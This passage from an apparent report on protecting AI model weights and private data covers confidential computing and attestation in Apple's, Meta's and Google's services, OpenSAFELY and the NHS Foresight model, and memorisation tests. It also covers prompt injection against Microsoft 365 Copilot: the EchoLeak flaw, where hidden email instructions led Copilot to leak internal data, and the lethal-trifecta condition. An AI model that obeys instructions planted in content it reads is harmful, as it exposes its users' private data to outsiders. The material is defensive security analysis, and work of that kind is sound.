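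Local control is a separate benefit that doesn't require publishing the weights. Los Alamos can run o3 on its own secret data even though the public can't download the model. This arrangement provides little of the outside scrutiny that Patry values, because few people can examine the model there. A release like Meta's was supposed to provide scrutiny without publication, and it might with a small group of recipients. With hundreds of recipients, a leak is likely enough that a developer should give out only weights it would be willing to publish.

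## Hardware that hides weights and user data from the operator

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network, but a computer has to decrypt the file to work with it, and whoever runs the computer can then read it. Customers therefore have to choose between sending their data to the developer and installing the weights themselves. Confidential computing uses hardware to hide the data from the operator. The data stays encrypted in the computer's main memory and is readable only inside a protected area, called an enclave or a trusted execution environment, that the operator can't look into.

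In theory, homomorphic encryption would be better, because it lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted throughout. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that the method doesn't yet scale to large language models, so practical systems depend on special chips.

When an AI model answers a question, the user owns the question, the developer owns the weights, and a third company often owns the machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out how all three could work together without trusting each other.

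### Proving which software is running

Before a phone sends private text to a server, it has to check that the server runs the promised software. The server proves this by attestation. As the server starts up, its hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads. The hash is a short number that would be completely different if one byte of the software changed. The hardware then signs the hash with a private key that only its chip holds, and anyone can check the signature using the chip maker's certificates.

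The signed statement also authenticates a public key whose private half stays inside the protected area. If the phone encrypts its data with that public key, only the protected area can decrypt it. In Meta's system for WhatsApp, the phone also generates a random number that the statement has to include, so a server can't reuse an old statement.

### One request from phone to server

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone's own chip. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens to each request:

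1. The phone puts together the user's text, the name of the model it needs and a few settings. It attaches a single-use credential, which proves that the request is valid without identifying the user.
2. The phone asks for a server through a relay that another company runs, so Apple doesn't see the phone's internet address. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, replies with a small set of servers that are probably free.
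3. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its attestation with a public log of approved software. It rejects any server that fails.
4. The phone encrypts the request and releases the key only to the servers that passed. Apple's other machines can pass the request along but can't read it.
5. A server decrypts the request, and the model works out an answer. The server's own private key stays in its Secure Enclave, a part of the chip that doesn't let keys out.
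6. The server returns the answer and deletes the user's data. It also picks new random keys for its disk at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.

Apple's original design protects a whole dedicated server. Processors from Intel and AMD can instead isolate one virtual machine (a simulated computer) on a server that also runs other software.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system, each aimed at a weakness of ordinary cloud services.

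| Requirement | What it demands | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Use the data only to answer the request, then keep nothing | Logs and debugging records preserve what users typed |
| Enforceable guarantees | Rely on technical barriers, and on no component outside the system | A load balancer that can decrypt traffic records thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault |
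| No privileged runtime access | Give staff no way round the protections, even in an emergency | An administrator who backs up a failing server copies user data with it |
| Non-targetability | Prevent attacks on one chosen user that don't require attacking the whole system | One compromised server holds the password to everybody's records |
| Verifiable transparency | Let outsiders check the promises and confirm that the live servers run what they checked | A new version starts logging more, and nobody outside notices |

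To meet the third requirement, Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a server and inspect it. The servers can't load new programs while they run, and they send out only logs and measurements whose format Apple has fixed in advance. These restrictions make faults harder to diagnose, but they also remove the "break glass" access that RAND's experts worried about.

To illustrate non-targetability with invented numbers, suppose Apple has 10,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request for 20 of them. An attacker who takes over one server can then decrypt about 0.2 percent of all requests, but can't choose whose, because the load balancer has no information about who sent each request.

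### What outsiders can inspect

Apple publishes the hash of every software release in a log that it can add to but can't secretly edit. It also publishes the software, so a researcher can calculate the hash and compare it with the log. Phones won't send data to servers whose software is missing from the log, so Apple can't quietly run a different version for some users.

Researchers can run Apple's Private Cloud Compute software in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* adds that part of the source code is public, including the program that filters the servers' logs, and that Apple pays rewards for serious flaws. Trail of Bits called the design exceptional, though its reviewers also found flaws.

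However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing it, and phones can use the release in the meantime. A harmful version could therefore do damage before outsiders could examine it. The log would still permanently record that Apple had run that version, which is a strong deterrent for a company that markets its products as private.

Attestation shows that the server runs the same software that researchers could examine, but not that the software is free of mistakes.

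### Releasing the key to the weights

A developer can use the same mechanism to protect its model. In Apple's system, the phone checks the server and releases the key that decrypts one request. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the developer's key server makes the check and releases the key that decrypts the weights.

The developer encrypts the weights and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage. When an inference server starts, its protected area copies in the encrypted file and sends the key server an attestation. The key server checks the attestation's signature and hashes. If the signature is valid and the hashes match software that the developer has approved, the key server encrypts the key so that only this protected area can read it, and sends it. The protected area decrypts the weights and starts running the model to answer questions. In principle, this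 would let a developer install a model at a customer's site without giving the customer a readable copy.

The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key server is. Using the hosting cloud company's key service is most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone who took over the developer's administrator account could change the service's rules and decrypt the weights. The cloud company could do the same. A developer that runs its own key server avoids these risks, but has to build a secure one and connect to it over an outside network. The third option is to generate the key inside the protected area and never let it out, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require.

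The developer also has to keep the list of approved software up to date. If the developer finds a flaw in an old version and forgets to remove that version from the list, the key server will still release the key to the flawed version.

All parties also need to know what the approved program does. They can read its source code, but the company that builds the program from it could add code that isn't in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a build process that always produces an identical program from the same source, so that each party can build the program itself and compare the results.

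The protection covers weights only while the model is answering questions. An unencrypted backup left over from training would defeat it.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design the company was working on, in which only a small program called a loader, running in its own virtual machine, handles the decrypted weights. The rest of the inference software, which changes often, can send requests to the loader but can't read the weights. The loader runs only code that several engineers have reviewed.

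Anthropic presented this as early research and did not promise a product. It also said it would, for now, rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines separate. Habryka's objection that a cloud company's own staff could access the weights therefore still applies.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

Protecting only the main processor would leave the weights readable as soon as they reached the GPU, the separate chip that does most of a model's calculations. Nvidia built confidential computing into its H100 GPU, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains how this protection works with an AMD processor.

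The GPU runs only firmware (built-in software) that Nvidia has signed. It produces its own attestation, which the protected virtual machine compares with reference values from Nvidia. If they don't match, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise the CPU and GPU set up an encrypted channel and exchange all data through it. The GPU also locks its debugging connections and performance counters, because the operator could use them to learn about the data.

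The H100 still doesn't encrypt its own memory or NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs that work together. Meta considers both gaps hard to exploit, since the memory sits inside the chip's package and nobody sells equipment for reading NVLink traffic. That is a fair argument about ordinary criminals, but an intelligence service can build its own equipment. The NVLink gap matters most for the largest models, which need many GPUs. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt NVLink.

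A chip without features that hide weights and user data from the operator can still be used if the processor controls all access to the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach isn't fully secure, because data may travel unencrypted between the processor and the chip.

### What the protection costs

The direct slowdown appears to be small. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reported that the protected area added less than 1 percent to the response time of a model with 32 billion weights, using inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The result comes from an unaudited research prototype and doesn't show how a much larger model would perform across many GPUs. The group also said that the slowdown becomes negligible only with a large enough model and long inputs, so it is probably greater for short requests to small models.

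Privacy rules create extra work that this test didn't measure. A chatbot server can normally save its intermediate results so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation with each new message. Meta's protected servers delete these results after every request, and the phone sends the full conversation each time. Engineers also have less information when something breaks.

### Google's and Meta's services

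Meta and Google have also built services on the same principles. Meta announced its service in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (April 2025), and Google announced its own in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (November 2025).

| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing | Private AI Compute |
| Hardware | Apple chips, and since 2026 also Intel and Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips |
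| Early uses | Apple Intelligence | Message summaries and writing help in WhatsApp | Suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones |
| Who checks the servers | The phone, against Apple's public log | The phone, against a log kept by Cloudflare | The phone checks the first server, and Google's internal systems check the rest |
| What outsiders can examine | All the software and part of the source code | The software, if Meta accepts them as researchers | Published hashes, and the reports of outside auditors |

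Apple lets outsiders check the most. Meta comes fairly close. Another company keeps Meta's log, and Meta says it keeps no code private, but it doesn't release its models or their system prompts. The security company NCC Group (2025) examined the design, attestation and settings of Meta's system. Users can also export a report from WhatsApp that shows what their phone sent and which servers processed it.

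Google's service requires more trust from users. Its servers get credentials by passing a check against values that Google keeps internally. At launch, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. An outside auditor had approved the design. But an audit only covers the system as it was at the time, whereas a phone can check a public log before every request.

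All three services have expanded beyond their first uses or are expected to. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* reports that Google named suggestions from its Magic Cue feature and summaries in its Recorder app as early uses, and promised more features. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes the private chat with its AI assistant that Meta added in 2026.

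Apple made the largest change. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) announced that Apple's most demanding requests would run in Google's data centres, on models Apple had built with Google's technology. Apple kept the five requirements and control over the software, but cautioned that the new servers would reach the full set of protections only gradually over a summer preview.

### Physical access to the servers

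In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server's memory hardware can defeat some of these protections on recent Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that such attacks also undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation, because it relies on the processor.

Intel replied that its memory encryption does not promise protection against such attacks, as it had stated in 2021. AMD took the same position. Intel advised anyone relying on a protected server to find out how well its owner physically secures it. It added that owners can prove which machines are theirs.

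The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected this defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), arguing that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. His view is supported by the definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. It defines a protected area as one that keeps out unauthorised parties, which, in Meta's summary, can include the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access. Intel was open about the limit, but a customer who had read only the definition would expect more protection than Intel offers.

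### When the operator is the attacker

Intel's reply is reasonable if the operator is honest. Suppose a hospital runs a model on servers in its own basement. Its main worries are hackers and careless administrators, and confidential computing protects against both. A locked basement door keeps out people who might physically tamper with the servers.

Intel's advice to ask about physical security is of little help if the operator itself is the threat, because the operator employs the guards, controls access to the building and decides who may open a server. A developer that follows the advice has to trust the operator's reply, although the technology was meant to make such trust unnecessary.

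A key server can require proof of ownership by refusing any machine that isn't on a list of known hardware. This stops an outsider from obtaining the key with a tampered machine at home, but it doesn't stop a hostile operator, whose machines would already be on the list. Apple keeps such a list for its servers in Google's data centres.

Apple addresses the problem more directly, since it assumes that some attackers will get physical access to a server and extract data. It photographs the components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server arrives. It also spreads requests across many servers, which limits what an attacker gains by opening one.

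This design works less well against an operator with time and staff. In the invented example of 10,000 servers, an operator who secretly opened 500 and extracted their keys could decrypt about 64 percent of requests, because most phones would have at least one of the 500 among the 20 servers they picked. The operator still wouldn't know who had sent a request unless its text identified the sender. The design does make mass spying difficult, since the operator would have to open 500 sealed servers without anyone noticing.

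Spreading the work across many servers does not protect weights, because every group of inference servers holds the same model and an operator has to succeed only once. The weights are also worth far more than one person's messages, so a more expensive attack is justified. Physical access is therefore a bigger problem for a developer that rents servers than for a phone user.

For its two highest security levels, RAND asks for protected areas that include defences against physical attack. Intel and AMD say they don't promise such defences. On present hardware, confidential computing can keep weights from a cloud company's administrators and from hackers who have taken over its software, but it can't be the only protection against the company itself.

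### What approved software may send out

Confidential computing controls who can look into the protected area, but it does not solve Lampson's confinement problem, because the software inside can still send out the data it reads.

This happens in normal use of Meta's service. When a WhatsApp user asks about the latest news, the model inside the protected area may search the web. It writes a query from the user's prompt and the conversation, and sends it in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. If someone asks about a friend's illness, the query may include the name of the illness, which then leaves the protected area.

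Meta limits how much user data web searches can leak. A query can have at most 100 characters, and the model can send at most five for each prompt. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to queries, shows users the exact queries and lets them turn web search off. But five queries can still carry 500 characters, enough for a name, an address and a bank card number. Meta says elsewhere in the document that prompt injection can't expose data to outsiders, because these features share nothing with anyone else. This can't be true while web search is on, and Meta itself gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries.

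Data can also get out through logs. Meta lets only approved types of log entry leave, and Google blocks all outgoing data by default, with exceptions. Both are allowlists, which protect users only if somebody checks each exception carefully.

The approved program decrypts the weights, so a flaw in it could let an attacker send them out through a connection the program is allowed to use. The attestation would still be correct, since the server would be running exactly the software the developer had approved. Developers therefore still need upload limits. Anthropic said it might limit uploads from the servers that hold decrypted weights, and might also require a safety classifier to approve each request before the model runs.

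### Trusting the chip maker

Users who don't have to trust the operator still have to trust the chip's maker. WhatsApp contains AMD's root key, which sits at the top of the chain that certifies each processor. If AMD certified a false key, or someone stole a genuine one, WhatsApp could accept a server with no protection. Meta says that defeating its attestation would take collusion with its hardware vendors, and it excludes this case from the threats it defends against.

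For many users this is still an improvement. AMD doesn't run WhatsApp's servers and has little reason to want anyone's messages, so an attack would need two companies to cooperate instead of one. This protects users less against a state that can put pressure on both companies.

The original version of Private Cloud Compute doesn't separate the two roles, because Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. Researchers can examine the software, but a public log can't reveal a flaw that Apple built into the chip. In Google's data centres, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. One dishonest chip maker therefore couldn't fool the phone on its own.

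## Health records that may be analysed but not taken away

Confidential computing hides data from whoever runs the computer. But software companies already hold England's medical records for family doctors (GPs), so the people to restrict are usually the researchers. Many researchers have good reasons to study the records, but every download creates another copy that the National Health Service (NHS) can't control. A secure data environment, or trusted research environment, lets approved people analyse the data without downloading it.

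### Why removing names is not enough

Organisations that share medical records usually pseudonymise them first, replacing each patient's name, address and date of birth with a code. All of a patient's events stay linked under that code, so a researcher can follow an illness over many years. But anyone who recognises a patient from one event can also read all the others.

The privacy campaign group medConfidential notes in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) that pseudonymised records still contain the dates on which a woman gave birth, which are almost certainly unique for a mother of three. There are about eight billion possible combinations of three dates within ten years, far more than there are mothers in England. Someone who knows the children's birthdays could therefore find her record and read every diagnosis in it.

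### How an analysis runs in OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY is a secure data environment that researchers and software developers at the University of Oxford built for Covid-19 research in 2020. OpenSAFELY's *Introduction* gives its coverage as more than 57 million patients. Their GP records stay in the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of patient record systems to the NHS. An analysis has six steps, which OpenSAFELY describes in detail:

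1. The researcher writes code and tests it on dummy data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones.
2. Once the code runs to the end without errors, the platform packages it and sends it to the data centre.
3. The code runs on the real records, which the researcher never sees. A public website shows who requested the run, when, and what it did.
4. The researcher views the resulting tables and graphs in Airlock, a tool inside the secure environment that restricts very large files and certain file types.
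5. The researcher removes any risky numbers and asks for the results to leave, explaining what each file shows.
6. At least two trained checkers mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. A file leaves only when both have approved it.

The checkers have passed an exam in this work and see the results but not the records. They handle most requests in under seven days. Researchers must publish their code with their results, or within 12 months of running it if they never finish the project.

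### What the checkers look for

A table without names can still identify someone, for example if it counts the patients at one village practice who have a rare muscle disease.

| Age | Patients with the disease | Of these, taking antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 to 59 | 6 | 2 |
| 60 and over | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 12 |

A villager whose 34-year-old neighbour has the disease learns from the first row that the neighbour takes antidepressants. Deleting that row doesn't hide this, because anyone can subtract the other rows from the total. Merging the first two rows protects the neighbour, because the table then shows only that 3 of 7 patients under 60 take antidepressants, not which ones.

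The third row has the largest count, but it is also a problem. All nine patients take antidepressants, so the table reveals the medication of anyone over 60 who is known to have the disease. A rule that only banned small counts would not prevent this. Releasing only the total row would be safest, but much less useful for studying how treatment changes with age.

Checkers also have to consider earlier releases. If last month's table covered 16 patients and this month's covers the same group minus one person, the difference between the two tables describes that person.

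### The Five Safes

British secure environments commonly organise their rules under five headings, the Five Safes. In *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), the Bennett Institute at Oxford, which develops the OpenSAFELY platform, explains how it uses them.

| Heading | Question | OpenSAFELY's main control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Ethics approval, a likely public benefit and permission from NHS England |
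| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted to do it properly? | Accredited training in handling confidential data |
| Safe data | How much could the data reveal? | Pseudonymised records, which the platform treats as still identifiable |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent misuse? | Code runs where the records are, and researchers can't browse them |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Two checkers for every file |

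The five controls support one another. For example, pseudonymisation is weak protection against someone who can search the records, but OpenSAFELY's researchers can't search them.

### What each party can see and prove

Structured transparency, the framework for sharing results without handing over the underlying data, also has five parts, which concern what each party can learn and verify. Bluemke and colleagues' definitions of these parts reveal gaps in OpenSAFELY's protection.

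Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it. OpenSAFELY limits researchers in this way, but TPP and Optum, which run the data centres, can still read the records. Encrypted processing could reduce their access.

Output privacy means that whoever receives a result can't work out anything more about the data behind it. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise to results and can put a strict upper limit on the risk that a recipient will work out more. OpenSAFELY's checkers use their judgement, which is more flexible but guarantees no such limit.

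Input verification establishes that the data came from the claimed source, and output verification establishes that the result came from the claimed calculation. OpenSAFELY is strong on output verification, since anyone can read the published code and look up when it ran. For input verification, readers have to trust the record suppliers and NHS England, which runs the health service.

Flow governance determines who can change what the data may be used for. OpenSAFELY relies on law and procedure for this, rather than on cryptographic methods that make a calculation impossible unless several parties agree to it. The health secretary's directions set the permitted purposes, which at first covered only Covid-19 research and since 2025 have included any healthcare topic under a pilot. NHS England approves each project, and no technical control can be used to check whether an approval was right.

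### Foresight

That last weakness caused trouble in NHS England's own secure data environment, a separate service where approved researchers work directly with de-identified records. In May 2025, King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* announced that researchers there and at University College London were training an AI model, Foresight, on NHS data from 57 million people.

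Foresight treats a medical history the way a language model treats text. Each diagnosis, operation or prescription is a token, and the model learns to predict the next one. To estimate a patient's risk, researchers have it generate many possible futures. If 12 out of 100 include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 12 percent.

An earlier version used the records of 1.5 million patients at one London hospital. *Foresight* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025) describes the national version, which has 243 million weights and a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens. It started from random weights, so everything it learned came from the records. Training took four days on eight Nvidia chips.

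The accounts differ on how much data Foresight was trained on. The slides by Ellershaw and colleagues give about 8 billion events from 57 million people, while their poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 13 billion from 51 million. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives over 10 billion events, dating from November 2018 to December 2023. The figures may differ partly because they were counted at different stages of the work.

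The data and the trained model were to stay inside the environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but, according to NHS England, had no access to the data, the model or its outputs.

### Why the doctors objected

On 29 May 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. NHS England paused it the same day. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* quotes the BMA's David Wrigley as saying that GPs had not known that data collected for Covid-19 research was being used to train an AI model. RCGP (2025) said that GPs are legally responsible for these records and that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their records in ways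 they haven't agreed to.

Neither body alleged that any data had leaked. They objected to the project's purpose and approval. In the terms of the Five Safes, the dispute was over whether the project was safe, though it ran in a safe setting.

It is debatable whether Foresight was Covid-19 research. *CCU078*, its entry in HDR UK's public register, has a title about modelling patient histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic" and mentions predictions about future pandemics. But it also describes a single model for all diseases, with uses such as spotting people at risk of emergency admission and simulating drug trials. It lists 29 datasets, including the GP data collected for the pandemic, although the developers' slides list only eight. The doctors had good reason to think that the project went beyond what GPs had been told.

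The approval process also had a gap. Foresight was one of dozens of projects under a single agreement between NHS England and a group of universities, coordinated by a centre within the charity Health Data Research UK. The health minister, Baroness Merron, told Parliament in *Medical Records* (2025) that independent advisers had reviewed the agreement repeatedly between 2020 and 2022. They had not reviewed the individual projects, which were approved by a committee set up under the agreement, with one NHS representative on it.

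NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of its advisers' meeting on 5 June, shows that NHS England had already ruled out new projects under the agreement. It sent the projects still awaiting approval to the advisers, and medConfidential reports that they declined to support most of them. medConfidential takes this as proof that the committee's standards were too low. That may be right, but at the 5 June meeting the advisers declined to support a heart valve study whose purpose they broadly approved of, partly because its paperwork described it as research in one place and as service evaluation in another.

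According to NHS England's Foresight page, last edited on 14 July 2025, the project is paused. NHS England does not appear to have published the outcome of its review.

### How a model can contain its data

If NHS England restarts the project, it will have to decide whether the model may ever leave the environment. A trained model can contain copies of some of its training data, which is called memorisation. Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the event that actually came next in a patient's record. The model can learn a general pattern for a common sequence, such as high blood pressure followed by a prescription for it, but it may improve its predictions for a patient with a very unusual history by storing the history itself. Someone who knows the first few events in that history could then enter them and get the rest.

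Eight billion events among 57 million people is about 140 each. A token from a vocabulary of 40,000 takes about two bytes, so all the events together take up about 16 GB. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 0.5 GB, or 3 percent of that. It is almost certainly too small to contain everybody's record, but that doesn't protect a patient whose record it does contain. A model this small would also be easy to copy, and an upload limit would hardly slow a thief down.

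The output checkers can't solve this by reading the file, because it consists of millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that secure environments all lacked mature ways of checking AI models and relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

### Testing a model before release

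Two British projects have since worked on the problem. GRAIMATTER published recommendations in 2022 on releasing trained models from secure environments, and SACRO developed software to help output checkers. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a set of tools that run simulated attacks on a trained model to measure how much it reveals about its training data. Other tools estimate the risk before training starts, so that researchers don't spend money training a model they won't be allowed to release.

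One of the attacks, membership inference, tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In the LiRA version, the tester trains comparison models, some with the record and some without, and measures how well each predicts it. The tester then measures the real model the same way. If its score is typical of the models trained with the record and rare among the others, the record was probably in the training data.

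This takes a lot of computing time for a large model. If each comparison model took as long to train as Foresight, 50 of them would occupy the same eight chips for 200 days. A tester could use smaller models, but the results would be less reliable.

Membership inference is also a less useful test for Foresight than for a model trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, where membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Foresight's training data covered almost everyone in England, so confirming that someone was in it reveals next to nothing. A more useful test would give the model the first half of patients' histories and check whether it predicts rare later events much better for patients in the training data than for similar patients left out of it. The slides by Ellershaw and colleagues list tests of accuracy and of differences between ages, sexes and ethnic groups, but none for memorisation.

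A model that passes these tests is known to resist only the attacks the testers tried. Training with differential privacy would give a mathematical guarantee, but it usually makes a model less accurate. The loss of accuracy tends to be greatest for rare diseases, which are among the conditions Foresight's developers most want to study.

The other option is to keep the model inside the environment, as NHS England has done so far. That works for research, but a hospital can't use the model to help a patient unless predictions leave the environment. Someone would then have to control who can query the model and check what its outputs reveal, much as a developer does when it offers a model only through an API.

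### What researchers give up

A researcher with a downloaded copy can look at the data, notice that a column makes no sense and fix the code in minutes. In OpenSAFELY, the researcher has to work out the problem from log files and summary tables, and dummy data won't contain every oddity of the real records. New users also have to learn the platform's own query language. The platform is hard enough to learn that OpenSAFELY pairs them with an experienced researcher, who helps them very intensively at first.

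Researchers can see their results in Airlock and improve the analysis before asking for a release, so the wait for output checks is less of a burden than it seems. Some worry more about having to publish their code, because others can reuse it before the researchers who wrote it get full credit.

Researchers who depend on someone else's data centre also risk losing access to the records, whereas they could keep using a downloaded copy. As of January 2026, researchers had temporarily lost access to the records that Optum holds because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding.

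On the other hand, anyone can start writing code on dummy data before applying for access, and can build on the published code of earlier projects. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) reports 181 projects by 32 organisations and 86 peer-reviewed papers. Nobody has measured how many papers the same researchers would have produced with downloaded data, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions have held back research. But the platform is clearly usable, and allowing downloads could have left copies of the nation's medical records with 32 organisations.

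The restrictions also brought political support that earlier schemes for sharing GP data had lacked. The BMA, the RCGP and medConfidential all wrote to the health secretary in favour of OpenSAFELY. They were also the main critics of Foresight, but they evidently don't object to all research on GP records.

### Who watches the operator

Appointing someone to supervise the use of data creates another party who could misuse it, which Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. OpenSAFELY addresses this for researchers with a public log, where any patient can see what they ran. But the log covers only activity on the platform, and an administrator at TPP or Optum might reach the records by another route.

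Such access is normal in large computer systems. The National Data Guardian is an official who speaks up for patients on how the NHS uses their data. NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request*, which concerns a different system, the NDIT, states that three engineers from the American company Palantir had administrator access to it, and that as of 15 June 2026 another 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access. NHS England says it controls this access tightly, but outsiders have no public log to check this against.

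Supervision of NHS England is mostly advisory. Its advisory group publishes minutes, which revealed much of the Foresight dispute, but the group includes NHS England staff, and NHS England makes the final decision. NHS England's data protection officer is reviewing Foresight, and medConfidential objects that NHS England is in effect investigating itself.

The Information Commissioner is an independent regulator that can enforce the law. medConfidential sent its complaint to the regulator in July 2025. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight after someone requested it that September.

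## Office assistants that read private data and outside messages

An office assistant can't hold back every result until two people have checked it, as OpenSAFELY can, because employees expect the assistant to search their mail and files and answer within seconds. It also reads messages from strangers, some of whom may want to mislead it.

### What Microsoft 365 Copilot can reach

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, can search a company's emails, Teams chats and stored files, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports 15 million paid seats.

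Copilot inherits the permissions of the employee using it, so it shouldn't show employees anything they couldn't open themselves. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that what they can open may still include sensitive content. For example, if someone in human resources mistakenly shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, hardly anyone would come across it by chance, but Copilot might find it as soon as an employee asks what a manager earns. A company can correct its permissions or use a Microsoft setting that hides chosen sites from Copilot.

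Permissions also don't determine what the assistant should do with its access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. An employee may be allowed to email any file to anyone, but doesn't want the assistant to send one when a stranger's message tells it to.

### Why a model obeys a stranger's email

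A language model receives the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens. It can't reliably tell the user's instructions from material it is only meant to work on. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command.

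Willison distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying something its developer forbids. In the cases this section covers, the user is the victim.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a prompt injection flaw in Copilot, which it called EchoLeak. The public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and disclose internal data to the outsider.

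Two controls failed. Microsoft's filter against injected instructions didn't classify the message as an attack, and Copilot's answers could carry data to an outside server. The permission system worked as designed, since Copilot opened only what the employee was allowed to open.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that the company fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft said no customers were affected and it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack. Microsoft's statement is the best evidence available, but outsiders can't check it because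 only Microsoft has the full records of what Copilot sent out.

### Emails that Copilot should not have summarised

Companies can also exclude certain content from Copilot by setting data-loss rules, which stop software from processing or sending material that carries a particular label. A typical rule covers every email and document labeled "Confidential".

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails despite such rules. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft confirmed it in a notice dated 3 February and blamed a code error that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The error doesn't seem to have affected other folders, although TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably include the incoming emails they reply to. Microsoft was rolling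 out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February.

Office365ITPros tested the rule after the fix reached its system, using a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The rule worked, but the reply still revealed that a confidential email about the project existed.

The reports of the bug are accurate, but some make it sound worse than the evidence shows. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, says the bug led to privacy breaches. However, the emails came from users' own sent messages and drafts, and none of these reports describes anyone reading an email they couldn't already open. Copilot did process material its customers had told it not to process. The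 failure is embarrassing because, as Office365ITPros observes, looking in Sent Items is an obvious way to test the rule.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

EchoLeak is an example of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Any AI system with all three is open to data theft, because an attacker only has to use the untrusted content to get the model to send out the private data.

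The condition is useful because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the message, and it shows where a repair can work. Willison lists similar attacks on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot, and says that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data left. Blocking every route is hard because loading an image or showing the user a link can be enough to leak data. A network allowlist helps, but an attacker may still be able to receive data through a service on the list.

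Vendors can't make this repair for people who assemble their own assistants. A user might combine a tool that reads private files with one that reads web pages and another that sends messages. As in Parisel's payroll example, the risk comes from the combination, which no vendor would have reviewed. A single tool can also have all three abilities. Willison's example is a tool for the code-sharing site GitHub that could read public comments from anyone, open private projects and publish changes.

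### Meta's Rule of Two

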